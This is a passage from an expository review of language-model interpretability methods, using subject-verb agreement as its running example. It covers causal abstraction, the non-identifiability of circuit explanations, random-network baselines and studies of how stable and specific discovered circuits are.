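Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real change with a probability of at least

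$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching an estimated 20,000 or so for ten features. Agreement involves few interesting changes, because each noun can only switch between singular and plural. Direct querying then amounts to the minimal-pair method, which shows how the model responds but not the steps that produce the response.

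### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a standard for judging explanations of a network's internal steps. A researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm with intermediate variables and matches each variable to part of the network's internal state. The explanation counts as faithful if changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's output.

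Suppose an algorithm stores the subject's number and then picks the verb. A researcher runs it on the base input "The key to the cabinets" but replaces the stored number with its value from the source input, "The keys to the cabinet". The algorithm then switches from "is" to "are". Copying the corresponding part of the network's state from the source run into the base run should make the network switch too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

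The matching part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. A researcher can first transform the state $h$ with a reversible function $\phi$, swap some of the new coordinates, and then transform back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_{\text{number}}(h^{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h^{\text{base}})\big)$$

Most studies use a linear $\phi$, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between algorithms.

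They make five assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are. No layer gives two different inputs the same state. For each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Finally, the network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted $\phi$ can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Each state identifies the whole input, so $\phi$ can recover the input from the state, compute the variable's value and place it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return a state that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires.

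For agreement, this means that even perfect interchange accuracy couldn't distinguish a variable for the subject's number from one for the first noun's number if the two numbers match in every sentence tested. The theorem covers only algorithms with the same outputs as the network, so the bigram rule is still excluded wherever it predicts a different verb, but comparing outputs is enough to exclude it without any intervention.

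Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. Their language task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear $\phi$, it matched Pythia models with random weights on 100% of interventions, even though those models can't do the task.

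One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved as the model became more accurate. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they object that some features appear to be encoded non-linearly, so a linear test might miss a variable that the model uses. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

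Another reply is that the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point too, and describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. However, they scored their learned maps on held-out examples, so testing on more sentences of the same type does not protect enough against this problem. A better test would be to fit the map on sentences with prepositional phrases and try it on sentences with relative clauses and new nouns.

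The objection is much less serious for Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, because their swaps needed no flexible map and carried over to new types of sentence.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If 1 stands for plural and 0 for singular, XOR is 1 exactly when a subject and verb disagree in number.

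They followed both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The steps differ, but the results are always the same. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

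Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less of the network unused, but no network had just one circuit reading.

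These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a redundant connection. Two different algorithms that both pass a causal test perfectly are a more serious problem. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

A language model differs from these networks in size, design and training. Nobody can list all its circuits, so researchers have to sample them.

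### Four ways an explanation can fail

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, and distinguishes four failures that researchers often treat as one.

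One reason is estimation error, where a finding would change with another sample or another training run. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons and reports those whose activity correlates with grammatical number at the 5% significance level. About 500 would pass by chance even if none were related to grammatical number. Researchers usually address this by correcting for multiple tests and repeating the training runs.

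A set of candidate explanations is misspecified when even the best of them fits badly. If a researcher considers only "the verb agrees with its subject" and "the verb agrees with the nearest noun", one will fit Marvin and Linzen's LSTM better than the other, but neither explains the LSTM's accuracy after object relative clauses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers non-identifiability the deepest failure. If someone tests a model only on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and concludes that it tracks the subject, the evidence fits a first-noun rule equally well. More sentences of the same form would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rules.

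The last failure is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what they claim. For example, a researcher might find that a probe can read grammatical number from the model's representation of "keys", then report this as evidence that the model uses number to choose "are".

Non-identifiability has two sources. Behavioural tests and probes suffer from underspecification, which means many explanations fit the same observations. Interventions suffer more from overdetermination, which means the model has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model has both a general agreement mechanism and a memorised continuation for the cabinet sentence, and the model's support for "are" equals the larger of their two contributions. The behaviour stays the same if researchers remove either mechanism, which makes each seem unnecessary, or if they keep only one,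 which makes that one seem to be the whole explanation. To discover that the model has both, they have to remove both or make them favour different verbs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a comparable network that lacks the mechanism. The simplest choice is the same architecture with random weights. In the paper's example, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. For the same reason, a probe for grammatical number might do well on a random network if it saw the same nouns in training and testing. It should fail on new nouns, because a random vector for "hinges" contains no information about whether the word is plural.

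Researchers can use other comparison networks for narrower questions. Resetting one block of layers tests whether those layers matter, and a partly trained model can show whether a finding depends on later training. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level. Such a comparison can expose a false discovery, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained model better than they fit the random one.

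### How stable circuits are in language models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that a circuit should be consistent and specific, as well as necessary and sufficient. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than other tasks.

They studied five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. These are the results with their main scoring method:

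| Parts counted | Median share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent. A second scoring method gave the same contrast, but its circuits contained different parts. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit). Under the main method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

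None of the six tasks tested grammar. Sentences from one agreement template are more alike than science questions, so the same neurons may recur more often across them. The lack of specificity is more worrying for research on agreement, because removing a set of heads and MLPs may ruin addition as well as agreement. A researcher needs to check this before calling the set an agreement circuit.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. Mahale tested the smallest GPT-2 on identifying the recipient in sentences like the one about Juana, and varied seven choices in the analysis, such as how to remove parts of the model and how to measure success, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a statement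 of which layers dominate and how many parts are involved.

Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) named early layers and many parts, and the next most common (28.5%) named late layers and few parts. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only which layers dominated in circuits of equal size, the dominant layers differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour happens, but not enough for an analyst to trust a single run.

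Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on copying from earlier in the prompt. If a prompt contained "A B C D", some other words, and then "A B C", the model should predict "D". They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and searched for a circuit three times for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

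The circuits worked almost as well on other word-frequency bands as on their own, although they looked specialised for common or rare words. Connections found in only one band's circuit helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by all five conditions were less accurate by themselves than the full circuits. Adding the connections shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of that gap.

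They then repeated the main tests on agreement, where a model had to choose "is" or "are" after a subject and an intervening noun of the opposite number. There were again 75 circuits, which kept about 90% to 94% of the models' accuracy on average. For nouns matched in length, a circuit was only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on its own frequency band than on the others. The difference was statistically significant in one of the five models.

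This result bears on the dispute about grammar and word counts. If models used stored noun-verb pairs for common nouns and a general rule for rare ones, a circuit found with common nouns should fail on rare nouns. It doesn't. But these circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, and Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test for differences inside a component. A list of noun-verb pairs inside one MLP would use the same connections for every noun. The subject was also always the first noun, so the shared computation could be a rule that the verb agrees with the first noun.

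To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In six models, separate interventions confirmed that the models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in models of this size.

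Another piece of their evidence, from the copying task, is weaker. They replaced a model's whole state at the last position with its state from a prompt in another band, and the answer nearly always changed to match that prompt. But the replacement worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the state may already contain the answer, however the model arrived at it.

Mahale disputes that differing circuits are interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two circuits agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and found a value of 0.015. However, the accuracy of Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, whereas nearly all of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for copying kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.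 The disagreement Mahale found may therefore be due to poor circuits. Kappa would also be near zero if removing the rest of the model caused errors more or less at random, even in circuits with the same mechanism. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and neither supports treating the circuit found by one search as the model's only mechanism.

The opposite mistake is to see one mechanism where there are several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's average preference. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The mixed circuit combined the circuits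 for the two tasks, but this could not be seen from its high scores.

The same thing may happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. A search over mixed agreement sentences might return a single "agreement circuit" that combines a memorised route for familiar phrases with a general route for the rest.

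### Choosing between explanations that fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the problem with one formula. An explanation $e$ implies answers to questions about the model, including what would happen under an intervention. Its error is

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{the model's answer to }q,\ \text{the answer implied by }e)\big]$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question $q$ comes up and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. The evidence identifies an explanation if only one admissible $e$ has the lowest error. Researchers who want a single winner can therefore admit fewer explanations or ask more questions.

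Restricting which explanations are admissible mainly helps with underspecification. A limit on length, for example, excludes an explanation that has a separate rule for every noun and distance. But a restriction may decide the dispute in advance. The best explanation will be a word-sequence count if only counts are admissible, and a rule about subjects if only those rules are. A high remaining error can show that the admissible explanations leave out something important, but a low one doesn't show that an excluded explanation would do worse. Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't favour "agrees with the subject" over "agrees with the first noun", because the first-noun rule is simpler.

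The main remedy for overdetermination is to run more tests on which the explanations disagree. For example, in "At the offices, the guard", replacing the internal state for the number of "offices" with its singular value should change the verb if the model follows the first noun, but not if it follows the subject. If the model instead uses a rule with gaps, it should be unable to use number information from a sentence with another noun in another position, which distinguishes this explanation from the other two. To find a memorised route alongside a grammatical one, researchers would have to intervene on both in the same sentence. However, they don't know in advance which interventions will separate the remaining explanations.

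The third response is to judge explanations by what they predict. Méloux and colleagues note that this has already settled one argument about whether a causal method describes a model's real mechanism. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. On this view, word counts and grammar can both be good explanations for different purposes. Counts give a prediction for every word of ordinary text. The agreement rule applies only to verbs, but it covers sentences nobody has written before. When the two predict different verbs, the model's choice shows which is more useful for that kind of sentence.

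A rule's predictive success should be compared with a simple baseline. If 90% of a model's verbs are singular, a rule that predicts 90% of them correctly is unimpressive, because always guessing singular would do as well. Useful predictions also won't satisfy someone who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm. If two explanations predict the same verbs through different internal steps, that person will see them as conflicting factual claims and need evidence that rules one of them out.
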